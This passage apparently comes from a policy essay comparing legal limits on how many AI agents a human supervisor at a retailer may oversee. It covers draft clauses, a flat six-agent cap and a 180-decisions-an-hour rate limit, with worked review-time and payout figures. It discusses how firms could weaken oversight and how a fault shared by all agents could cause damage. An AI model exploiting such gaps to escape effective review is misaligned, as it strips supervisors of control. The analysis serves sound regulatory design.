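| Change at the retailer | Draft clauses | Flat limit of six agents | Limit of 180 decisions an hour |
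|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180, with 3.3 minutes | 180, with 3.3 minutes | 180, with 3.3 minutes |
| Agents work four times as fast | 120, with 5 minutes | 720, with 50 seconds | 180, with 3.3 minutes |
| Supervisors prove they need only two minutes | 300, with 2 minutes | 180, with 3.3 minutes | 180, with 3.3 minutes |
| Firm flags 1% instead of 5% | 180, with 7.8 minutes | 180, with 7.8 minutes | 180, with 7.8 minutes |

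The last row looks like an improvement under all three rules, even though four-fifths of the cases the firm used to flag no longer reach anyone. No cap can reveal this without compulsory random sampling.

A flat number works best where records are poor and the work changes slowly. A supervisor can cite it when refusing a seventh agent, and an inspector doesn't have to check anyone's estimate of review times. It would suit a small retailer that uses the same agents for years, but it fails badly when agents speed up.

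A limit on the rate of decisions handles speed better than the draft. If the agents became eight times as fast, each would need 50.4 minutes of review an hour. The formula would then give a cap of zero, and the retailer would have to slow its agents down to use them at all. A rate limit could stay the same. It also limits the damage from a fault that all the agents share. If they began granting every request, at an average of $50, a supervisor's agents could pay out at most $9,000 an hour, whereas agents eight times as fast could pay out $72,000 under the flat limit. Limiting the damage matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, for which Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will always work.

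But a rate limit alone does not require anyone to review the decisions, and the firm could count one instruction covering 1,000 customers as a single decision. The retailer's law would probably work best with a rate limit that counts each customer separately, combined with the draft's clauses on tasks, sampling and records. The rate limit could replace the limit on agents once the regulator trusted the firm's records.

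A duty of control without a numeric limit, like the engineer's responsible charge, works better than a cap when cases are few and very different. Suppose the retailer also sells to businesses, and its agents investigate a handful of disputes a week worth $50,000 each. An average review time would mean little, and a good supervisor might handle two disputes one week and eight the next.

For ordinary refunds, the duty would give a supervisor with 20 agents no number to cite, and the regulator would have to prove that a minute per review was too short. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that legal accountability is already strained when one person oversees one agent, and that the problem becomes acute when one person answers for many. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes addressing this with software that sorts and summarises agents' work for supervisors. Such tools could help a supervisor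 meet the duty, but a firm could also use them to justify giving that supervisor more agents.
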